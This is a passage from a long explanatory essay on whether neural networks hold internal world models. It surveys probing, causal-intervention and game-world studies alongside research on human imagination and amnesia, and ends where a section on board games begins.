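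Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. After placing its bet, such an agent can do no better than wander at random until the bet is settled, and it may win without ever finding out. It needs to know only a general probability, which in the earlier example is how often cats leave kitchens, not where this cat is.

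*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with a low average loss cannot often have the same memory after histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Suppose one video shows a cat walking into the kitchen, another shows it walking into the bedroom, and both end with the same empty hall. A minute later, the cat is in the kitchen with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 80%.

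The requirement covers only distinctions that the tasks test. If the camera rarely returns to a room in a generator's training clips, training does little to reward remembering what was there. A table of past histories would also count as memory under Nayebi's definition, and researchers have proposed further conditions to rule out such trivial world models.

### When training finds the real variables

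Even if a network must keep some hidden state, it might not use the variables that a person would. It could store the positions of two balls, the sum and difference of those positions, or some stranger mixture, and predict equally well. In general, observations alone do not determine which hidden variables produced them.

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), Zhang, Chen and Chen show that a preference for simple solutions can lead a network to learn the hidden variables behind its data if it has enough different tasks. They treat all variables as strings of bits and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of bits that any term of its formula multiplies together. For a single task, going straight from input to answer is never more complex than working out the hidden variables first. With many tasks, the network can work out the hidden variables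 once and reuse them. If there are d hidden bits, reuse is certain to be simpler once the total reduction in degree across tasks exceeds d². With ten hidden bits and a reduction of two per task, that takes 51 tasks. Predicting varied text plausibly involves many more, although the proof assumes a network that always finds the simplest solution.

LeCun, who doubts that language alone is enough, co-wrote a paper with a similar result for a system that learns from related views of a scene, such as neighbouring video frames. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a training method that gives the two views similar representations while forcing the representations as a whole to follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, the best solution recovers them exactly, apart from a rotation. Distorted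 versions do worse because they change more from one view to the next. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between views, the quadratic part of a distorted version has a correlation of only 0.81, and the cubic part 0.73.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, in the class of worlds they consider, no other distribution gives the same guarantee. The guarantee therefore does not cover the location of a cat that is in one of two rooms. The method produces representations, not pictures, so the theorem does not apply directly to video generators.

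### Unseen views of a room

*Neural scene representation and rendering* (2018) describes a system that Ali Eslami and colleagues at DeepMind trained on simulated rooms containing a few simple objects. One network turned each picture of a room, and the camera's position, into a list of numbers. The researchers designed the system to store the scene as the sum of these lists. A second network took the sum and a new camera position and drew the view from there. It could show the room from angles that none of the given pictures covered. When the pictures left part of the room hidden, it drew different plausible versions of that part on different attempts.

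The second network got all its information about a particular room from the sum, so the sum had to represent that room. The system fits the definition of a world model unusually clearly, but it does so because its designers built it that way, supplied the camera positions and kept the rooms simple. Engineers have since built three-dimensional representations into some simulators. Most large video generators have no single built-in representation of a scene and would have to learn an equivalent in training.

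### Maps in models that only read text

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023 without a built-in map. They trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. On places the probes had not been trained on, the R² for the largest model was 0.91, but for locations within New York City it was only 0.36. More complicated probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the coordinates were present in a simple form.

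Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could succeed without any map in the model. If the model only represented which country a place was in, the probe could learn each country's position during its own training and assign every place to the middle of its country. They therefore left out whole countries when training the probe. The error for those countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where lower is better and guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence of a real map.

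The more serious objection is that the text already contains a rough map. Articles about neighbouring towns mention the same rivers, languages and foods, so a record of which words appear together will place those towns close to each other. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models*, using the same places as Gurnee and Tegmark. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. No network processes the name, so the vectors serve much the same purpose as an input baseline.

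Probes on these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Part of the gap exists because a word vector cannot distinguish places with the same name. When Barenholtz used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles instead, they predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model. The language models were better mainly at putting places in the right country. Within a country, every method ordered places poorly.

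*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains mathematically why this happens. Co-occurrence statistics lead to representations built from waves of increasing frequency, which a linear probe can add together to approximate a coordinate. The months of the year still form a circle, in the right order, even after every direct co-occurrence between two months is removed. Neat geometry is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than word statistics. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 for longitude treated as a loop around the Earth, but word statistics might produce a loop too.

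Barenholtz's results do not show that the map is absent, since a language model trained only on text can learn a map only from word statistics. Such a map would still count as a model of the world if the language model computed its answers from it.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this by intervening in two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They changed the activations for a city's name so that a probe would read its position more accurately, and the models became better at predicting words such as the city's country. When they made the probe's reading less accurate, the predictions got worse. This is evidence that the models use something connected with location. But country is also what word statistics capture best, so the edits may have strengthened or weakened an association between the city and its country without changing any representation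 of where the city is. The evidence would be more convincing if moving a city to a new position in the model changed its distances to many other cities to match.

Even a map that passed this test would contain only general knowledge. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their finding as a basic ingredient of a world model rather than a complete one, because it does not include how anything changes. Storing Lyon's location does not require a model to track a particular scene, as describing a room would.

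*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, came closer to showing a model working out a hidden fact. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, the models could often name the city, such as Paris, and answer other questions about it without being shown the distances again. The method was unreliable, especially with GPT-3.5.

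Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain this result well. A word vector for the code number would record that the number had appeared near "Tokyo" and near various distances, but not which distance belonged to Tokyo, and identifying the city depends on that pairing. One distance places the city on a circle, a second usually narrows it down to two points, and a third picks one of them. A model could do this with a map, or it could do without one by comparing the distances with those it had learned for Paris, London and other famous cities and choosing the best match. A code number for an empty spot in the ocean would help distinguish these explanations, because there would be no known city to match.

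## The view that recombination and world-modelling are not alternatives

Supporters of the third view accept that networks join pieces of their training data, but deny that this keeps them from tracking a scene. People also build imagined scenes out of past experience, yet they can often answer questions about the layout of a room they have just made up. On this view, whether a system models a scene depends on which parts it recombines. It could join surface pieces, such as patches of pixels or stretches of wording. Or it could give new combinations of values to variables that describe a scene, such as which object is where, and compute the picture or sentence from those.

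### People imagine by recombining memories

The idea that people imagine by recombining memories is old. *St. Augustine's Reflections on Memory and Time* quotes a passage in which Augustine describes constructing future actions and events from a "storehouse" of past impressions. In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed a modern version, the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. It holds that the main function of episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through, is to supply details that people can recombine to simulate events that have not happened. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, adds that this would explain why memory is so prone to error, since a system suited to flexible recombination is less suited to exact copying.

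The hypothesis leaves open whether a supply of details is enough. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) compared five men who had amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for remembering events, with ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. Each man heard ten short cues, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and described the scene he imagined. The researchers told the men not to retell a memory, and kept a card with the cue on the desk so that the patients would not lose track of the task.

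The patients' scenes scored 27.54 out of 60 for overall richness, and the controls' scored 45.06. After each scene, the men also picked statements that fitted what they had imagined, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images". An index of spatial coherence based on these choices averaged 0.10 for the patients and 3.68 for the controls. The patients mentioned about three-quarters as many suitable objects as the controls, but they made fewer than half as many references to where things were, and half as many to thoughts, feelings and actions.

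Hassabis and colleagues gave one patient photographs of relevant objects, along with a sound and a smell, for each new scene, but his scores did not improve. They should have improved if imagining a scene only required retrieving its parts and joining them. The patients nevertheless rated their sense of being in the scene about as highly as the controls did (3.46 and 3.65 out of 5), so that sense is a poor guide to whether a scene is coherent.

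Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, came closer to separating the two abilities. They asked patients with the same kind of damage how events might have turned out differently. The patients could take an episode apart, add and recombine elements, and change the order of events about as well as healthy people, so they could recombine, at least in tasks that did not require picturing a scene. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a review, points out that the recombination of details also doesn't explain why such patients struggle to navigate. Losing the ability to represent a layout would explain their difficulty with both navigating and picturing scenes.

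Researchers do not agree on this interpretation. One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, describe a patient with a similar profile, Jon, and note that both men retain some working hippocampal tissue. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* cites other patients who gave a normal amount of detail, and suggests that the rest may struggle because they have lost more of their past, which would mean they lack pieces after all. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* replicated the basic finding in further patients, whose coherence averaged −1.61 against 3.58 for controls, but the cause of the impairment is less certain.

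### Recombining variables instead of pictures

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a computer model of how memories could supply the material for imagination. One network, standing in for the hippocampus, memorises each picture after a single exposure. When it receives random noise, it reproduces one of the stored pictures. A second network learns from 10,000 of these replays. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder turns the list back into a picture. Each picture shows a simple room containing one object. The pictures vary in the object's shape and colour, the wall colour and the viewing angle.

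To imagine a new room, the model chooses new values for the latent variables and decodes them. It can pick values typical of a category, take values part of the way between two remembered rooms, or transfer a difference from one pair of rooms to another:

z_new = z_A + (z_B − z_C),

where each z is the list for one room. If B shows a sphere and C shows a cylinder in an otherwise identical room, adding their difference to another room with a cylinder produces that room with a sphere.

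The result of recombination depends on what is recombined. For example, one picture might show a ball at mark 10 on a track, and another might show it at mark 30. Averaging the pictures gives two faint balls. Averaging a variable that encodes the ball's position, then decoding the result, gives one solid ball at mark 20. Both methods recombine the same two memories, but only the second produces a possible scene. One would expect a system that joins pictures to produce the three-legged trousers of the patchwork theory.

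The latent variables meet the definition of a world model used here because the decoder computes the picture from them, even when the room never existed. But Spens and Burgess designed the network to work that way and tested it on simple still pictures. Their model shows that recombination and a world model can coexist in one system. Whether they do in a large language model or video generator remains open.

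The model also makes mistakes that look like recombination. It reconstructs handwritten digits as more typical than they were, and unusually close views of a scene as wider. After learning lists of related words, it often recalls a related word that was not on the list, as people do. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a newer model that stores compressed stories and uses a language model to rebuild them, and the rebuilt stories are also distorted. A plausible detail with no basis in the input is therefore weak evidence that a system has no representation of the scene, because the system may have one and fill its gaps with typical values.

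Researchers are still working out what the brain's own variables are. Rolls (2026), in *Mental Scene and Memory Construction and the Hippocampus*, sets out a theory in which one group of neurons represents locations in a scene and another network links each location with the object or person there. The represented location can shift with eye movements even when the scene is not visible. Such a system could put a remembered person in a remembered street where that person had never been, and still keep track of the person's location.

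### How people tell imagined from perceived content

A system that can generate scenes also needs a way to distinguish them from what it perceives. In an experiment that Mary Cheves West Perky published in 1910, none of the people imagining objects on a wall noticed that a projector was showing faint pictures of the same objects there.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested three explanations of how people tell what they perceive from what they imagine. The first is that imagined and perceived signals are separate, so people do not confuse them. The second is that people discount whatever matches their intention to imagine, which would explain Perky's result. The third is that the two signals add up, and people judge the total to be real if it is strong enough.

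In the experiment, 272 people imagined a striped pattern at a given angle while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, a real pattern gradually appeared in the noise until it was barely detectable, either at the imagined angle or at right angles to it. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real patterns could appear would start looking for them. When the angles matched, 41% judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25% when the angles differed. In the matching condition, those who judged the pattern real also reported more vivid imagery than those who did not (an average of 3.12, against 2.16).

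The third explanation predicts both results. If the threshold for "real" is 1, a faint pattern with a strength of 0.6 falls short, but matching imagery with a strength of 0.5 brings the total to 1.1. Very vivid imagery could also cross the threshold without any pattern. In a second experiment with 339 people, Dijkstra and Fleming showed only noise, and those who wrongly reported a real pattern had again imagined more vividly than those who did not (2.8 against 2.29).

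Strength is probably not the only cue. *Imagery*, a review, points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without taking them for real, and can often move an image at will. But the experiments separate the ability to represent something from the ability to know where the representation came from. Someone who mistakes an imagined pattern for a real one still represents a pattern. Likewise, a model that describes a missing X-ray is wrong about where its description came from, but that error alone does not show whether it has an internal representation of an X-ray.

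### New mathematics as a test case

Originality does not prove that a system does more than recombine. Mathematics is a demanding test of originality, because a new result must also be correct. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that the map can then also be undone as a whole.

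The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z to

( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. For the second point, 1 + xy is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with a computer proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

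In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the check "extremely quick" but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel at once, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao then rebuilds the map from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three points can share one result.

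The counterexample is therefore both a new result and a new arrangement of old parts. A supporter of the recombination view can point to the old parts, while a supporter of the world-model view can argue that nobody finds an arrangement this exact without representing how the parts interact. Deciding between them would require knowing how Fable found the map. Novelty alone is easy to achieve, since 14 of the 16 black-and-white patchworks described earlier were new. Correctness is much harder, but a model that writes out its reasoning can keep intermediate results in its written output, so even a correct derivation doesn't require an equally detailed internal state.

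The same applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, which Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal version has 17 million lines of code. A computer can check every line, but the code doesn't record the computation that produced the proof.

### A world model without understanding

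Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use a similar distinction in *Beyond World Models* to argue that even a true world model falls short of human understanding. They use "world model" to mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules for how those states change.

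Their main example, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first one. If the network finds a divisor, a particular row falls. For 641, that row stays standing. A system that tracked every domino could predict this and explain it by pointing out that no neighbouring domino fell. But the explanation that covers the whole pattern is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact contained in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

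Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about proofs. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in a particular order, as well as whether each one is valid. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper on physical theories, where someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

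One reply is to add "641 is prime" to the states that the world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi object that if researchers can add any abstraction they like, no failure could count against the world-model account. This objection is fair when researchers add a state after a failure, but it has less force when they name the state in advance. For example, they could take a network that predicts how the dominoes fall, probe it for whether the input is prime, change its representation of that fact, and check whether it now predicts that the other row will fall.

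Gupta and Pruthi's argument limits what we can conclude from the evidence for world models, without disputing that evidence or claiming that AI systems cannot understand. For example, a video generator could track a ball behind a screen without representing why balls bounce.

### Whether the third view leaves anything to test

Critics can object that the third view dismisses a real question. If a world model can consist of recombined parts, then the view seems compatible with any output and with every position in the debate. The comparison with people does not answer this objection, because evidence that human brains recombine variables is not evidence that a given network does.

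Supporters can reply that the two kinds of recombination lead to different results in experiments, for example in how sensitive a system is to hidden facts. In a story, someone puts a key in the left of two identical drawers, and later someone else swaps the drawers while they are closed. A system that tracks the key will place it on the right, while one that relies on which words appeared together will tend to answer "left". If the story leaves out the swap, the system that tracks the key should change its answer to "left".

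Another difference is consistency across questions. A researcher can ask a model to imagine five objects in a row, then ask which object in each pair is further left. Each question starts from the same point in the conversation, so the model cannot copy its earlier answers. There are ten pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, but only 120 match a possible order of the objects. A system that guesses each answer separately will be consistent about 12% of the time. With eight objects, the chance falls to about 1 in 6,700.

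Finally, the network has to use the variables to compute its answer. In Spens and Burgess's model, changing the latent variables changes the picture because the decoder has no other input. In a large network, researchers have to establish this by intervention. If they change the key's represented position from the right drawer to the left, answers about what each drawer contains should change, while answers about the drawers' colour should stay the same.

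A model could pass these tests for some details of a report and fail them for others. In the earlier example of the sleeping cat, the armchair might come from a location the model tracked and the paw from training data. Researchers would then have to test each detail separately.

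## What would count as a world model inside a network

To find out whether a model's report of an armchair comes from a location it has tracked, researchers need a definition of a world model that an experiment could contradict. Li and colleagues proposed one after hearing heated arguments in which it was unclear what people disagreed about. Their definition concerns a network's internal state, so accurate answers alone cannot satisfy it.

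### Two routes from the world to a floor plan

The definition starts with a world W, such as a living room that a robot vacuum is cleaning. An observation function α, here the camera, turns the world into the network's input X. The network turns X into an output Y, the motor commands. Researchers split the network at some layer into f₁, which computes activations Z from the input, and f₂, which computes the output from Z.

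Let M be a simplified version of the world, such as a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The activations contain M as a world model if

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. On the left, the function φ₁ goes straight from the real room to the position on the plan. On the right, the camera records the room, the network computes its activations, and the function g reads the position from them. In other words, g is a probe, and it has to give the right answer whatever the state of the room.

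Both functions have to be simple, or every network would qualify. Researchers often require g to be a weighted sum. For φ₁, which acts on the world itself, Li and colleagues accept judgements that a person can readily make. They expect the equation to hold only approximately, because many networks probably combine a world model with rules of thumb.

Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The world consists of the reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, X is the text so far, and Y is the next character. M is the reviewer's sentiment, and φ₁ is a human reader's judgement of it. The probe g reads the activation of a single neuron, which predicted sentiment as well as the best systems of the time. The network received only the reviewers' text, not their feelings, so the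 neuron corresponds to a hidden state.

### Learned, emergent and causal

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude cases that meet the equation for uninteresting reasons. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover M directly from the input. The input baseline tests this condition. Li and colleagues doubted that the maps Gurnee and Tegmark found in language models met it, and Barenholtz's later comparison with word vectors partly supported their doubt.

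A sequence of inputs can contain information that no single input shows. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that, for a system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state, though perhaps in a distorted form. A pendulum has two variables, angle and speed, so five measurements of its angle are usually enough. Similarly, several frames of a rolling ball already contain its speed, so a probe that finds the speed in a video generator's activations may have found only information that was already in the input.

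A world model M is "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment, so finding sentiment inside it is unsurprising. Similarly, finding the position of a cat in a generator's activations means little if the cat is visible in the frame being generated, but is more interesting if the cat is outside the frame.

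Finally, a world model is "causal" if the rest of the network uses it. The activations might have two parts, one containing a perfect floor plan and the other containing everything that f₂ actually reads. In the strictest version of the condition, M determines the entire output, which Li and colleagues think unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. The weaker version requires M to determine only some aspect of the output, such as whether the text is positive:

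h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

where h extracts that aspect from the output and φ₂ predicts it from M. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the sentiment neuron at 0 or 1 while the network wrote. At 0 it wrote negative reviews, and at 1 it wrote positive ones.

These conditions also explain why the tic-tac-toe table mentioned earlier does not qualify, despite its perfect accuracy. About 550,000 sequences of moves lead to only 5,478 boards. Suppose the program has a separate unit for each sequence. A weighted sum could read the current board from the active unit, but only by storing the right board for each of the 550,000 units, which would copy the table into the probe. The probe would have no basis for decoding a sequence left out of its training, because nothing in the program connects that sequence to others that end in the same position.

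The definition also allows a "local" world model, which exists only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. A chatbot might track the rooms of a house in a detective story but rely on word associations in a poem about a house. Zhang and colleagues, who proved that a preference for simplicity can lead a network to the variables behind its data, use a stricter definition that requires the network to recover all of those variables, up to a simple transformation. It also assumes that the data determine the variables completely, which excludes cases such as a cat whose location the evidence leaves uncertain.

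### Judging by what can happen next

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, propose judging a model by the continuations it allows, without examining its activations. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. For example, putting a key in the left drawer and then swapping the drawers leaves the key in the same place as putting it in the right drawer, so the same things can happen next. If two histories lead to different states, the continuations the model allows should differ where the true ones do.

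Checking only the next step can be badly misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. It fails only when tested on continuations long enough to fill a column. Transformers trained on taxi routes also did well on single turns but badly on the stricter test of longer continuations.

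The criterion cannot exclude a lookup table, because a complete table gives the right continuations after every history. A network that tracks the state but uses it poorly later can also fail the test. The criterion also checks only which continuations are possible and ignores their probabilities. In the earlier example of the cat and food bowl, any sequence of clinks and silences is possible whichever room the cat is in, so a model that did not track the cat would pass. For uncertain worlds, researchers must therefore compare probabilities, as the work on belief states does.

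A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues have to choose a threshold below which a continuation counts as impossible. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by searching for a legal sequence of chess moves after which the model's next move is illegal. One such sequence proves that the model does not always follow the rules. They found such sequences for every chess model they trained. In most of these models, the board position that a probe could read from the activations had no causal role in selecting the next move, so the probe's success did not show that the model was using the board position.

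A later proposal tests how a network learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train a network further on a small set of examples in which the answer depends only on the state. In the drawer stories, the arbitrary answer might be "red" whenever the key is on the right and "blue" whenever it is on the left. A network that organises its input by state should answer "red" for new stories that end with the key on the right, however the key got there. Across many such tasks, it should also give different answers for different states, since a network that always answered "red" would treat identical states alike without distinguishing different ones. The test shows which generalisations a network makes easily, but it is less direct evidence about how the network produced a particular sentence before the extra training.

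### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label check for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word to one of 45 part-of-speech categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these categories, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

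A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have achieved most of its real-task score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. When they cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on the real task barely changed and selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

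A similar control for scenes would assign each object a random room and keep that assignment the same in every story. If a probe can learn that the teapot is always "in the attic", it could also have learned where teapots usually are, without using any information from the particular story.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same category, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. A probe that does badly at memorising might still be able to work out a property from context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the activations. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs a long description, even if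 it is just as accurate as one that doesn't.

Even a linear probe can recover variables from a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through 256 random waves into a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly. With enough different mixtures of the variables available, some weighted sum of those mixtures will come close to each variable's original values.

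Their remedy includes running the prediction in reverse, from the variables to the activations. In networks with 1,024 units, the variables explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. This is a demanding standard for a language model, whose activations also have to represent grammar, style and much else besides the layout of a room. Another of their tests, which is easier to apply to scenes, is to train a probe on one visual style and try it on another with the same arrangements of objects. If the probe fails, it has probably learned something about the style instead of the arrangement.

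### When any algorithm fits

Interventions seem to solve the problem, since they test whether the network uses what a probe finds. Causal abstraction uses interventions to compare a network with a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If researchers replace its value with one from a sentence where the giver was named first, the answer should change to "Kristi".

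To do the same in a network, researchers need to know which part of the activations corresponds to the variable. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They copy those numbers from one run into the list from another run, convert that list back into activations and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would.

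Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that the network gives the right answers, that each layer preserves all information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it. The map can then compute the algorithm's variable from the preserved input and choose activations that lead to the required answer. Because the map does this computation, the network could match the algorithm perfectly while computing something else.

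In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had been trained. This favours linear maps, but the researchers could not find a principled reason to rule out all others, and some networks store information in non-linear ways.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that the theorem limits explanation but does not make the method useless. It accepts that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives researchers control over the network's output. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested one of the flexible maps on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. By the same standard,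 a map fitted to stories about cats in kitchens should also work for stories about dogs in gardens.

The reply also lists three requirements for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong. Researchers can look for such errors. If a generator's activations place a cat in the bedroom when it walked into the kitchen, and its output then puts the cat in the bedroom, the mistake is evidence that the generator uses a representation of where the cat is.

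*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting maps to linear functions does not remove the problem. Suppose an activation a is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman, and no later step uses it. Another activation, b, makes the next verb plural when it is above zero, and is −1 in all these sentences. A linear map can represent the two activations as a and b − a. If researchers copy a from a woman's sentence into a man's and hold b − a fixed, b rises from −1 to +1 and the verb becomes plural. The map has created a link that makes the network appear to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

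Sutter and colleagues found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Researchers had proposed that such models add two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. A linear map seemed to locate this variable, because copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the directions the map had used, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. The model may have compensated for the loss, but the result suggests it normally adds in some other way. An intervention is therefore more convincing if deleting the same activations also harms performance.

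### Where the views part

With these definitions and safeguards, the dispute over a report about something unseen comes down to five points:

- whether the activations encode anything about the unseen thing beyond what the input already contains;
- whether the network uses it to produce the report;
- whether it forms one consistent state;
- whether that state develops while nothing shows it;
- whether the system marks it as imagined.

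The recombination view predicts that a probe trained on the model's activations will do no better than a baseline that uses only the input and general word statistics. The world-model view predicts that the probe will do better when the answer depends on combining facts about one scene, such as where an object is after someone swaps two drawers. An invented garden has no true layout to check the probe against, but researchers can test whether activations recorded before the model mentions a gate predict where it will put the gate.

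It is harder to show that the model uses the information, because a defender of the recombination view can accept that the information is present and deny that it affects the output. An experiment would have to change the model's answer by changing the represented location. Altering the activations until the model outputs "kitchen" is not enough, since the alteration might act on the word directly, as in the example of the verb.

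This makes consistency especially informative. If researchers move the cat from the kitchen to the bedroom in the activations, the model should also change its answers about which room is empty and who will find the cat at bedtime. Separate associations would not change together like this. Networks do not always connect facts that belong together. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), networks learned artificial worlds in which one action undoes another, as walking back through a door undoes walking through it. Networks trained to predict only the next state correctly predicted 0.4% of the transitions left out of training, while those trained on combinations of actions correctly predicted 99.0%. On the third view, results here should be mixed, with some parts of a scene connected and others filled in from familiar patterns.

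Representing how a scene changes over time goes beyond Li and colleagues' definition, which deliberately leaves out how actions change a state. A generator that stored the cat's last visible position would have a world model of a sort, but the cat would still be in the doorway when the camera returned. Another generator might store the cat's position and speed and calculate the new position only when it had to draw the cat again. Its video could be correct even though it had not updated the cat's position internally while the cat was out of view. Probing the network's internal state during that time can distinguish this from continuous tracking.

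Marking something as imagined is independent of the other four points, as the missing X-ray case illustrates. The model's activations must differ depending on whether an image is attached, and that difference must affect the report, so that without an image the model replies that no X-ray has arrived. A difference in activations alone would not be enough, because the input differs too, and the simplest baseline would detect that.

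## Evidence from games and toy worlds where the true state is known

In a board game or a simple simulation, researchers know the hidden state exactly because their own program tracks it. The network they study receives only a list of moves or a partial view of a scene. They can check a probe's reading against the true state, and when they change the network's activations, they can calculate what the new output should be. Supporters of the world-model view use such worlds to look for the state inside a network. Sceptics also use them, because a network that relies on shortcuts will eventually produce something the exact rules forbid.

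### A board the network never sees

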